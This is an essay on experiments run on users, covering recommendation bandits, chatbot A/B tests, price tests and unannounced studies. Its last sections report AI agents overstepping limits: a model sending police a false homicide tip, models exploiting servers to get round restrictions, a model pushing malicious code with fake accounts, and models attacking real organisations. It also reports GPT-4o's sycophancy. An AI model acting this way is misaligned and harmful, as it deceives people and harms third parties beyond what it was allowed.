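The gaming platform Roblox uses Thompson sampling to choose the thumbnail image that advertises each game. Thompson sampling usually starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for a new image. This is far too optimistic when good images succeed a few per cent of the time. Against an established image with a success rate of 5%, the new image would be chosen in 95% of the random draws until its first results arrived, which takes three to seven hours at Roblox.

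In *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead calculated a starting belief that gives a new image a chosen probability of beating the current best one. They tested probabilities of 3% and 10% for 20 days, randomly assigning games rather than users. The share of displays that led to a play session of reasonable length rose by 0.20% and 0.19%, respectively. The share that went to images other than the eventual winner fell from 64.1% to 52.1% and 50.6%. Some of this improvement probably came from keeping old data, because Roblox's existing system discarded all its data on a game's images whenever a new one arrived.

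Roblox adopted the 10% setting partly because it found the winner faster in complicated cases, although new images won about 72% of the time with either setting. The other reason was that game developers, who can follow the test on a dashboard, could barely see a 3% share there, and some thought their new image wasn't getting a fair chance.

The American retailer Target used LinUCB, an algorithm then 16 years old, to arrange its product pages. In *Designing for the Next Click*, Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026) describe how it chose seven of 18 candidate rows of recommendations, such as "Users also Viewed", and ordered them. The test covered 30% of traffic for almost two weeks, and half of those visitors got the old fixed order. On the website, clicks rose by 4.9% and the rate at which visits led to orders rose by 2.8%. In the app, the increases were 2.4% and 0.23%. The algorithm's estimated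 losses from exploring levelled off after three days. The bounce rate, the share of visitors who leave straight away, held steady. Rath and colleagues infer from this that the experiment didn't harm anyone's experience, but a steady bounce rate would rule out only harm bad enough to drive people off the page.

Employees of the companies concerned wrote all these studies, and a company has little reason to publish a test in which exploration annoyed its customers. A university experiment had less flattering results. For *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild*, Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) ran a 25-day quiz with ten questions a day. Their program used the answers of 859 earlier players to guess which questions would suit each newcomer, while a control group got random questions.

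Of the 713 people who registered, 328 never played. The program did not clearly affect participation, as 53.1% of its group started a quiz, compared with 54.9% of the control group. Players who got its questions improved more between the early and late days, by 6 percentage points, but this result is based on only 52 people who answered enough questions in both periods. In broader samples of 93 and 96 people, the difference was about 3 points and could have been chance. The program was rewarded for correct answers, so it could also have succeeded by finding questions that people already knew how to answer.

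People decided how much each of these programs explored. Engineers at Yahoo tuned $\alpha$ on one day's data, Facebook fixed the share of exploratory videos at about 6%, and Roblox settled on 10%. None of the programs planned ahead, and they could choose only from options that people had supplied. They are evidence that exploration is worthwhile on a large scale, but they provide little evidence of which experiments a planning agent would devise.

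### When one group's presence makes another worse off

The platform studies mostly report averages over all users, which can hide harm to a minority. Raghavan and colleagues proved that a minority can do worse because a majority uses the same learning system.

Their example is a program that gives driving directions and has to learn which of two bridges is faster. Out of 10,000 travellers, 9,500 belong to the majority and can reach only the top bridge. Of the 500 in the minority, 475 can reach only the bottom bridge, and the other 25 can take either. The program uses LinUCB, so the bonus it gives a bridge shrinks as more people cross it.

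When everyone uses the program, it has 20 times as much data on the top bridge as on the bottom one. The bonus for the bottom bridge is therefore more than four times as large, and the program tends to send the 25 travellers that way. If only the minority used it, most of its data would be on the bottom bridge, and it would tend to send these travellers over the top bridge instead. The majority's presence therefore hurts them if the top bridge is slightly faster and helps them if the bottom one is.

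The two groups want the same thing, since the faster bridge is faster for everyone. The harm comes entirely from where the program gathers information. No algorithm can do well in both cases, because the difference between the bridges is too small to detect in time. That small difference also makes the harm in the example tiny. With a million travellers, 2,500 would have a choice, and sending all of them the wrong way would lower their combined score by 2.5 points, on a scale where each trip is worth about half a point. The proof doesn't establish how large this kind of harm is in real services. Under certain conditions, a program that never deliberately explores avoids it almost completely.

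Two of the studies above contain hints about which users bear the burden of experiments. At Google, the system's uncertainty was almost unrelated to how active a user was (correlation 0.02), so it probably didn't explore much more on occasional visitors than on regular ones. It was more uncertain about new and unpopular videos. Lebedeva and colleagues simulated newcomers whose tastes had nothing in common with earlier users' tastes. Starting from the earlier users' data still improved the average result in the first few sessions, but the worst-served newcomers ended up worse off than if the program had started from scratch.

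### Live tests of chat assistants

Companies also test chatbots on their users, mostly by comparing fixed versions. The best-documented failure is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), before approving an update the company normally runs automated evaluations and safety checks and has experienced staff try the model. It then gives the model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they use it.

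The automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them, and decided to trust the users' response. It released the update on 24 and 25 April. The model turned out to endorse people's doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

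Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation, for which the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled the team after the A/B test showed that users kept coming back.

The test was badly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of user ratings that the update had added as a training signal. OpenAI thinks this signal probably made the model more agreeable. If people like flattery, a test of whether they like a model will favour one that flatters them. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later said that it would let concerns about a model's behaviour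 block a release even when A/B results are good.

Engagement is still a common measure of success. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a family of chat models whose developers A/B test every update and judge success mainly by how many people engage with the models and how deeply. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) calls randomised experiments the standard for deciding whether a change improves engagement with an AI assistant. In the programme it studied, each result took seven days and a typical experiment could settle only a few of the comparisons teams wanted to make, so the paper looks for ways to predict results without testing changes on users.

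Some evidence suggests that engagement can be a poor measure of what is good for users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also went on for longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people already absorbed in a conversation may have prompted such messages. But a company that selected models for long conversations could unintentionally favour those that express romantic interest or claim to be sentient.

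Customer service has a more concrete aim, but a test can still fail to show whether it was met. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a trial of a new support assistant on 5% of traffic, with 1,346 users and a control group of 1,328. In a wider sample of English conversations, the new assistant offered to connect users to a human in 2.03% of responses, down from 9.43%. The share of users who reached a human barely changed (8.56% and 8.20%), which suggests that the assistant wasn't keeping people from help they needed. It is unclear whether more users solved their problem. The estimated increase was 5.1 percentage points, but the true change could have been anywhere from a 2-point decrease to a 12-point increase.

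Slingshot AI's tests of its mental-health chatbot, Ash, come closer to experiments that a machine helps to design. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method in which AI agents guide the search for better versions of the chatbot's written instructions. In each round, the company tests one to three new versions on users against the current one. Clinicians review the new versions first, and any that do worse on automated checks for safety or sycophancy are dropped.

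The main measure of success is whether people return the next day. Slingshot AI chose this over a standard depression questionnaire because the software records it automatically, whereas many users don't complete questionnaires. The company also cites a study of Ash in which people who used the chatbot more improved more on that questionnaire. But people who are getting better may find it easier to keep using an app, so a version that brings more users back isn't necessarily better at treating depression.

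## Price experiments on shoppers

An online shop can vary its prices as easily as a news site can vary its headlines. But a shopper who gets a high test price has to pay more or go without, which is a much bigger loss than seeing a dull headline. Sellers run these tests because a seller who stops experimenting, like Rothschild's, can stay at the wrong price permanently.

### Finding the best price

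A demand curve shows what share of customers would buy at each price. The most direct way to estimate one is a balanced test, in which the seller randomly assigns equal numbers of customers to each price on a list. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, describe such a test at ZipRecruiter, a website that matches job seekers with employers. In September 2015, 7,867 small firms reached the payment page for new subscribers, and each got one of ten monthly prices at random. The usual price was $99.

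| Monthly price | Share of firms that subscribed | Revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|
| $19 | 36% | $7 |
| $39 | 32% | $12 |
| $59 | 27% | $16 |
| $79 | 29% | $23 |
| $99 | 24% | $24 |
| $159 | 20% | $32 |
| $199 | 18% | $36 |
| $249 | 17% | $42 |
| $299 | 13% | $39 |
| $399 | 11% | $44 |

An extra customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so this revenue is nearly all profit. If ZipRecruiter offered each price to the same number of firms, the test brought in about $27.50 per firm, while the best price would have brought in $44. ZipRecruiter missed out on the difference, about $16.50 per firm, because it didn't know the best price in advance. The test still earned slightly more than the old price of $99 would have.

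A bandit algorithm loses less, because it moves customers away from poor prices while the test is still running. But an ordinary bandit treats the ten prices as unrelated and has to learn about each one separately. *Dynamic online pricing with incomplete information using multiarmed bandit experiments* (Misra, Schwartz and Abernethy, 2019) improved on this by using the economic principle that someone who would buy at one price would also buy at any lower price, so the share of buyers can't rise as the price rises. (This paper is by Kanishka Misra; Dubé's co-author is Sanjog Misra.)

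Each result therefore limits what could happen at other prices, which economists call partial identification. Suppose ZipRecruiter had tried only $19 and $249. At $19, 36% of firms subscribed, so at most 36% would subscribe at $99, bringing in at most $36 per firm. Because $249 brings in $42, a program could discard $99 and the three prices between $19 and $99 without trying them on anyone. It would first need enough customers to be fairly sure of the two percentages, because chance can distort them. In the table, for example, slightly more firms subscribed at $79 than at $59.

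The method assumes nothing else about the shape of the demand curve. Misra and colleagues proved that it is asymptotically optimal, which roughly means no other method can do much better in the long run. In a simulation based on a real pricing experiment, their algorithm raised profits by 43% during the month of testing and by 4% over the year, compared with a balanced test. A 43% gain in one month is worth a little under 4% of an ordinary year's profit, so most of the benefit probably came from losing less during the test rather than from finding a better final price.

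*Nonparametric Pricing Bandits Leveraging Informational Externalities to Learn the Demand Curve* describes a later algorithm that also uses results at one price to learn about others. In simulations, the algorithm consistently earned over 95% of the best possible profit, and it was especially useful when the best price was near the bottom of the list of prices.

Some sellers can change a price only a few times. *Dynamic Pricing and Demand Learning with Limited Price Experimentation* deals with a seller who knows that the true demand curve is one of a limited set. If the seller may change the price once, the largest possible loss grows like the logarithm of the number of sales periods. With two changes, it grows like the logarithm of that logarithm. For a million periods, these values are about 14 and 2.6, ignoring constants, so a second change greatly reduces the largest possible loss. Groupon,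 a daily-deals marketplace, adopted the method, and a field study there found a significant effect on revenue and bookings.

All these results measure what the seller loses. A faster search may help or hurt shoppers, depending on whether the most profitable price is low or high. If it is low, a bandit algorithm soon stops charging the high prices. At ZipRecruiter the most profitable price was high, so a bandit would soon have stopped offering the low ones.

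### What ZipRecruiter did with the results

Doubling the price from $99 to $199 reduced subscriptions by only a quarter. Customers who paid more were also less likely to renew, but Dubé and Misra found that the prices ranked almost the same by revenue over four months as over one. A month after the test, ZipRecruiter raised its basic price for small firms to $249.

Dubé and Misra then used the same data to work out a separate price for each firm. Before reaching the payment page, firms had answered questions about themselves and the job, such as which state it was in and whether it came with medical insurance. A statistical model used 12 of these answers to estimate how each firm would react to different prices. The recommended prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277, whereas the best single price for everyone was $327. The company's managers capped the individual prices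 at $499, mainly because they thought higher ones might damage customers' goodwill.

A test of personal prices ran from late October to mid-November on 5,315 new small firms. About a quarter of the firms were offered the old price of $99, another quarter were offered $249, and the rest were offered personal prices. Revenue per firm was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personal prices. Personal prices earned 84% more than the old price but only 10% more than a flat $249, and that smaller difference could have been due to chance.

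Most of the extra money therefore came from discovering that ZipRecruiter could charge everyone more, which required no information about individual customers. When Dubé and Misra left the firms' characteristics out of their model, the best single price was $324 instead of $327.

Whether customers gained from personal prices depends on the price used for comparison. No firm in the November test got a personal price below the original $99. Compared with a single price of $327, 63% of firms would have paid less under the model's uncapped prices. But total consumer surplus, the difference between what customers are willing to pay and what they do pay, would have fallen by 25%, because the firms that paid more would have lost more than the others gained. With the $499 cap, the fall was 2%. Compared with the $249 that ZipRecruiter actually charged, the capped personal prices reduced consumer surplus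 by 11%.

The firms with higher personal prices tended to be larger, with about 20 employees compared with 10 at the other firms, and to offer more benefits. Dubé and Misra suggest that someone who cares about inequality might prefer personal prices for this reason, even though customers as a whole lose. They use $327 as their main comparison because they expect the company would eventually have learned its customers' demand. That is reasonable in the long run, but a firm that needed to hire in late 2015 would have paid $99 if nobody had run the experiment.

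The scheme also worked partly because customers couldn't easily compare prices. A firm saw a price only after completing the whole registration, which is one reason Dubé and Misra give for expecting that firms wouldn't change their answers to get a better deal.

### The Instacart tests

Instacart, an American company that delivers groceries from other companies' shops, bought the pricing-software company Eversight in 2022. Instacart advertised that the software could increase a shop's sales by 1% to 3% and its profit margin on additional sales by 2% to 5%. It also wrote on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment", so by its own description, shoppers had not consented to these experiments.

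According to Instacart, any one shopper would see price changes on only a few products, and the changes would be "negligible". Across many shops, these changes would form an orthogonal array, a plan that varies many things at once in combinations that let analysts separate the effect of each.

The think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union investigated the tests in *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025). In September 2025, 437 volunteers took part in five sessions, four by video call and one in a conference room in Washington. In each session, they opened Instacart at the same time, selected the same shop and put the same 18 to 20 products in their baskets. They took screenshots of the prices and bought nothing. Three of the shops were Safeway supermarkets and two were Target branches. Many submissions were incomplete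 or showed the wrong shop or package size, so the researchers analysed 193 of them.

They found more than one price for 74% of the products. For these products, the highest price was 13% above the lowest on average, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway had five different prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. The total for a basket of groceries varied by about 7% on average. At a Safeway in Seattle, for example, the same groceries cost some volunteers $114.34 and others $119.85 or $123.93.

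Volunteers fell into groups whose members all saw the same price for each product. At the Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly everyone belonged to one of seven groups, but the groups didn't get consistently low or high prices. One shopper with the cheapest basket in a test still got the highest price for peanut butter and carrots. This pattern fits a company varying many prices independently better than one simply charging some people more.

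Groundwork Collaborative tested whether age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart explained the price differences, and found no meaningful effect. This fits Instacart's account that it assigned customers to test groups at random by product category and location, without using personal or demographic data. But 193 volunteers spread over five tests are too few to rule out small effects, and they weren't representative of the American population. Instacart also said that some manufacturers may use data on people's behaviour when offering discounts on its platform.

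Instacart added that most customers see the standard price. That doesn't show whether the tests mostly raised or lowered prices. In Seattle, 62% of volunteers saw the highest of four prices for a box of crackers, so the other prices may have been temporary reductions. In North Canton, Ohio, by contrast, nearly 63% got one of the two cheapest baskets. Groundwork Collaborative emphasises that 92% of the Seattle volunteers would have paid more than those with the cheapest basket, but they would not necessarily have paid more than they would without a test.

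Some of the variation affected only how good a price looked. Everybody at one Washington Safeway could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some people and $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 for others. A seller could use this kind of variation to measure how much an apparent discount increases sales when the real price stays the same.

The shops did not always control the tests either. Instacart said ten retailers were testing prices through its platform, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and didn't set the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it collected Target's public prices and added a charge to cover its own costs. At the time of the study, it was testing how large this charge should be.

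### Would it cost a family $1,200 a year?

Groundwork Collaborative estimated that the price differences could be about $1,200 a year for a household of four. This is 7% of $17,424, Instacart's estimate of what four adults spend on groceries in a year. It compares a household that always gets an expensive basket with one that always gets a cheap basket, so it assumes that Instacart keeps each household at the same price level all year.

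If Instacart reassigned people at random, the differences would largely average out. Suppose a household spends $335 a week, and each bill is equally likely to be 3.5% ($11.73) above or below the middle of the range. After 52 weeks, the standard deviation of its total spending would be $11.73 × √52, or about $85, which is half a percent of the annual bill. If the household stayed in each group for a month, the standard deviation would be about $176. A household that got the higher prices all year would pay $610 above the middle of the range.

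Instacart described its tests as short and randomised, which supports the lower figures. The researchers recorded prices at a single moment in each test and didn't follow households over time, so they had no evidence that the same people kept getting high prices. The $1,200 is best read as an upper limit for a very unlucky household.

Price experiments can still cost households money even if the price differences average out. If the test prices were higher on average than the prices shops would otherwise have charged, every household would pay part of the difference. Shops also run these tests to set more profitable prices later, and any resulting increase applies to everybody. ZipRecruiter's ten test prices averaged $160, and its new price after the test was $249. Nobody has published similar figures for groceries on Instacart.

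### How the tests ended

The three organisations published their findings on 9 December 2025. Eight days later, Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had opened an investigation into Instacart's pricing software. On 22 December, Instacart announced that it was immediately ending retailers' price tests on its platform, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. In its statement, Instacart admitted that the tests had "missed the mark for some customers". A $60 million settlement between Instacart and the FTC in the same week concerned delivery fees and subscriptions, not the price tests.

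Instacart still lets shops and food brands test promotions and discounts. For shoppers, these tests may differ little from price tests, since someone who doesn't get a test discount pays more than someone who does. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) describes a Consumer Reports survey in which 72% of recent Instacart users didn't want the company to charge people different prices for any reason.

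### Which rules reach a random price test

American states have responded mainly to "surveillance pricing", in which a seller uses personal data to decide what somebody pays. The rules in the table come from *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig of the law as of 2 September 2026.

| Rule | Effective date | Main requirement | Does it reach a random test that uses no personal data? |
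|---|---|---|---|
| New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | 10 November 2025 | Sellers must tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price | No |
| Maryland's Protection from Predatory Pricing Act | 1 October 2026 | Large food shops and delivery services may not use personal data to charge a particular customer more for tax-exempt food | No |
| Connecticut's surveillance-pricing rules | 1 July 2027 | Retailers and delivery services may not set customised prices based on personal data; other online sellers must generally disclose it | No |
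| New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act | 1 August 2027 | Nobody may use personal data to vary the price of groceries | No |
| New York's One Fair Price Act | Not yet law on 2 September 2026 | Would ban most pricing that uses personal data to charge customers different amounts | No |

All of these rules have exceptions or limits, for example for loyalty schemes or publicly advertised discounts. Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) points out that Maryland's law covers only price increases, while New Jersey's also covers reductions and lets customers sue. *Surveillance Pricing Under the Microscope* (2026), by the law firm Kelley Drye, adds Vermont to the states with such laws. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers pricing software that uses competitors' data, so it wouldn't stop a shop from experimenting on its own customers.

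If Instacart's description of its tests is correct, these laws would not have prohibited them, because nothing about the shopper would have influenced the price. A regulator might still object that a shop has to recognise someone, perhaps by their account, to show them the same test price on every visit, and that this is a use of personal data. A shop that chose people for a test because of what they had bought before would be much more likely to break these rules.

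ZipRecruiter tested prices on businesses. If a grocer did the same with shoppers, most of the laws in the table could stop it from setting personal prices, but they would not stop the kind of random test that led ZipRecruiter to charge everyone 2.5 times as much. Limiting the data that sellers may use doesn't always help customers. In some of Dubé and Misra's simulations, consumer surplus was lower when ZipRecruiter could use only some of its customers' characteristics than when it could use all of them.

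New York's disclosure law has led to a dispute with Instacart. In January 2026, the state's attorney general asked the company for details of its algorithmic pricing and complained that its disclosures were on a page that customers could reach only through fine print. A federal judge rejected retailers' legal challenge to the law. According to *Surveillance Pricing* (2026), their appeal was still pending in April.

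The FTC cannot ban personalised pricing altogether, but it can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In August 2026, it proposed a policy under which a seller would probably break the law by failing to disclose personalised prices where customers don't expect them. All seven examples in the proposal, *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), involve personal data. In one, a grocery chain charges a customer more for milk because data show that several children live in the home.

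In its proposal, the FTC argues that shoppers reasonably expect to see the same price as anyone else at the same place and time. A secret random price test also violates that expectation, so the FTC could make a similar argument against one, although the proposed policy doesn't. Existing guidance against fictitious "original" prices is more directly relevant. It applies whether or not the seller uses personal data, and Groundwork Collaborative suggests that Instacart's varying crossed-out prices may have conflicted with it.

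On 28 October 2026, the FTC ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target to explain how they set prices. The orders are part of a market study and, as James notes, are not findings that any of the companies broke the law. The FTC had closed an earlier study, which began in 2024, because it had questioned consultants and software suppliers rather than sellers. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the FTC as saying it had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from that study.

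The new orders also cover pay. Ride-sharing and delivery companies may offer drivers different amounts for the same job, based on data such as their phone use and the offers they have accepted before. By varying its offers, a company could learn the least each driver will accept, much as a shop can learn the most a customer will pay. The FTC is mainly interested in personal data here too, but it has asked for the inputs, tools and procedures that the companies use to set prices and pay, so their answers may also reveal random tests. The companies have 45 days to reply, so their answers are due around mid-December 2026.

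## Unannounced experiments on users, communities and organisations

Instacart's shoppers learned about its price tests only after volunteers compared screenshots. In most other well-documented cases, the experimenters revealed the experiment themselves, sometimes years later. People designed all of these experiments, which are the best evidence of how unannounced tests can harm those subjected to them. In 2026, AI agents also acted on real police, government and volunteer websites without permission. Some of their actions look like experiments from the outside, but that doesn't establish whether the agents were trying to learn anything.

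### Users of Facebook and LinkedIn

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts on its home page. Adam Kramer, the Facebook researcher who led the study, later said the company ran it because many people worried that friends' happy posts made readers feel left out, and because the company was concerned that gloomy posts might keep users away.

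A program labelled a post positive if it contained at least one positive word, and negative if it contained at least one negative word. For some users, it left out each positive post with a probability between 10% and 90% whenever they loaded the feed. For others it did the same with negative posts, and for control groups it left out posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in all these users' own posts.

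Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word in every thousand, and slightly more negative ones. Users who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer negative words and more positive ones. These results contradicted the worry that seeing happy posts makes people feel worse. Both groups also wrote less than their control groups, which is useful information for a company that depends on people posting.

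Nobody knows whether the experiment harmed anyone. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, cites the psychologist Tal Yarkoni, who thought talk of manipulation was overblown because the effect was so small. That is fair for the average, but the effect could have been larger for a few people who were already unwell, and the researchers measured mood only by the words people posted.

The users found out in June 2014, when the study appeared in the journal PNAS. *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook Bit by Bit, attributes the outcry to complaints that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that the study had no meaningful outside ethical review. PNAS responded with an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which mentions questions about informed consent and the chance to opt out.

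The outcry didn't stop other companies from running large tests. LinkedIn has a tool called People You May Know that suggests new contacts. Between 2015 and 2019, the company randomly varied how many of the suggestions were "weak ties", meaning acquaintances rather than close contacts. The NZ Herald reports that the first wave of tests, in 2015, had over 4 million subjects and the second, in 2019, had more than 16 million. Members entered a test by viewing the tool's suggestions.

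Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022), in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*, used the results to examine an old sociological theory that people hear about jobs mostly through acquaintances. They found that weaker ties led to more job moves, but only up to a point. When the strength of a tie was measured by the number of shared contacts, moderately weak ties led to the most moves. In less digital industries, strong ties were more useful. Members formed 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs during the period, but these totals include connections and jobs that the experiments did not cause.

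LinkedIn didn't tell its members that they were taking part, according to UPI (2022). Jordan News' *LinkedIn ran social experiments on 20 million users over five years* points out that the tests could have affected some people's livelihoods. If some mixes of suggestions lead to more job moves than others, members who got the less useful mixes had a slightly worse chance of finding work through the site than other members did. None of them could have noticed, because they couldn't see which suggestions had been left out. The public learned of the experiments only when the paper came out in 2022, seven years after the first wave.

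Both companies' experiments were fixed tests.

### A debating forum

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit discussion forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". A team at the University of Zurich used deltas to measure how persuasive AI-written arguments are.

Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* describes how the team posted AI-generated replies from dozens of accounts from November 2024 to March 2025. The researchers read each reply before posting it to check that it was not harmful or unethical. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 comments on a forum with 3.8 million members. The accounts had invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man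 opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

The team compared three kinds of reply. The first was generic. The second used another language model's guesses about the person, such as their age, gender and politics, based on their earlier posts. The third came from a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. In its instructions, the team falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent.

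According to the team's draft paper, the AI-written replies earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the comparison wasn't randomised, since human members choose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in. The comparison among the three kinds of AI reply is more reliable. Personalised replies succeeded 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, so profiling individual members, the most intrusive part of the experiment, barely raised the success rate.

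The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers, who wrote to them afterwards as a planned "disclosure step" (Ho, 2025). In the message, quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject's importance justified it. The moderators told the members in late April 2025. Reddit called the study "improper and highly unethical" and announced formal legal demands against the researchers. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

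Some members had discussed painful subjects with a bot posing as a person. The experiment also harmed people whom the bots never answered. A forum of this kind works only if members believe that others mean what they write, and any of them may now wonder whether a stranger with a moving story is a program. The researchers later decided not to publish.

AI wrote the arguments in this case, but it had no part in deciding to run the experiment. The researchers picked the forum, the three kinds of reply and the measure of success.

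### Software reviewers and website owners

A test on an organisation affects whoever handles the test. Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether the people who review changes to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, would notice flawed ones. They submitted a few flawed changes under invented names and said they had made sure none became part of the software.

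The reviewers learned about the experiment from the researchers' own paper. In April 2021, when more poor-quality changes arrived from the same university, a senior maintainer stopped accepting its contributions. Volunteers then rechecked more than 400 earlier ones and found that most were sound. A handful of test submissions had led to this extra work and cast suspicion on colleagues who had no part in the study. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper.

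Later that year, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University sent automated e-mails to websites to find out how they handled people's requests to see their personal data. The e-mails appeared to come from members of the public. Many cited European or Californian privacy law and asked for an answer by the legal deadline.

This was a routine question for a large company, but to someone who ran a blog or a small club's site it looked like the first step of a lawsuit. Some owners spent hours trying to work out whether the law applied to them, and some paid lawyers for advice. Recipients compared notes online and traced the messages to the study. In December 2021 Jonathan Mayer, the Princeton researcher in charge, apologised, stopped the e-mails and promised to delete the responses.

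Suppose software sends 1,000 messages like these, 600 recipients each spend half an hour on them, and 20 each pay a lawyer $500. The sender spends almost nothing, while the recipients lose 300 hours and $10,000. If the sender's payoff leaves out those losses, even trivial information justifies sending the messages. The main practical limit on such studies used to be the researchers' time, and an AI agent that can write and send e-mail largely removes that limit.

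### AI agents on live websites

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, sent a message to the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders, saying it "may have information regarding this case". It claimed to have seen a person who matched the description near the street where the murder happened, though the site contained no description.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reconstructs the episode from Anthropic's account and press reports. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Anthropic noticed the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police in early October.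 According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

Little harm followed, apart from the time the police spent on the matter. But a detective who had received the tip would have had no way of knowing it was false.

It is very unlikely that the model was testing how police handle tips, although it had sent a made-up statement to an institution, as the Princeton and Radboud researchers had. It left the fields for a name and contact details empty, so no investigator could reply, and it could have learned at most whether the form worked. Anthropic concluded that the model had "only been producing example content", but said that its view might change with further analysis.

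Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this with other cases, some on the websites of American government agencies. In one, a model couldn't reach a university's scientific tool, so it exploited a flaw in the university's server. In another, a model working on a statistics project got data from a state agency without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model can't complete its task as given and works around the restriction instead of stopping. It describes the real-world impact as minimal.

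An agent that works around a restriction is trying to reach what the restriction blocks. It may have to learn something about the server to do so, but it isn't trying to find out how the university or the agency will react, and its goal is best served if nobody reacts at all.

### An attack that resembled an experiment

A more serious case occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It gave Claude Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model, a hacking exercise that required retrieving a piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software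 project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

This closely resembles what the Minnesota researchers did, which also involved harmful code, invented names and an unsuspecting reviewer. But the researchers were studying how careful maintainers are, so they would have learned something whether the reviewers caught the flaws or missed them. Claude Mythos 5 was trying to get the data, so it gained only if the maintainer said yes.

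The model may have learned from the maintainer's reactions and adjusted its approach. That alone would be passive learning, and the published accounts describe pressure on the maintainer but no probing.

Models had a similar motive in the incidents that Anthropic analysed in September. During hacking exercises, four of its models broke into the systems of real organisations that had nothing to do with the exercises. A mistake in the set-up had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions said they had no access. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted records. Anthropic found no sign that any of the four models had goals beyond the assigned task.

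### Agents that investigated their surroundings

One of those four models, an internal research model, did act in order to learn. It spent a significant part of its run testing whether the internet it could reach was real. Most of the evidence suggested that it was, but the model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, and attacked. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most re-runs from points in the same record it continued.

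The proof that free information can't hurt assumes an agent that updates its beliefs correctly. This model collected good evidence but interpreted it in the way that let it continue, so its tests protected nobody. The model was also testing a computer network, and anything it learned about people was incidental.

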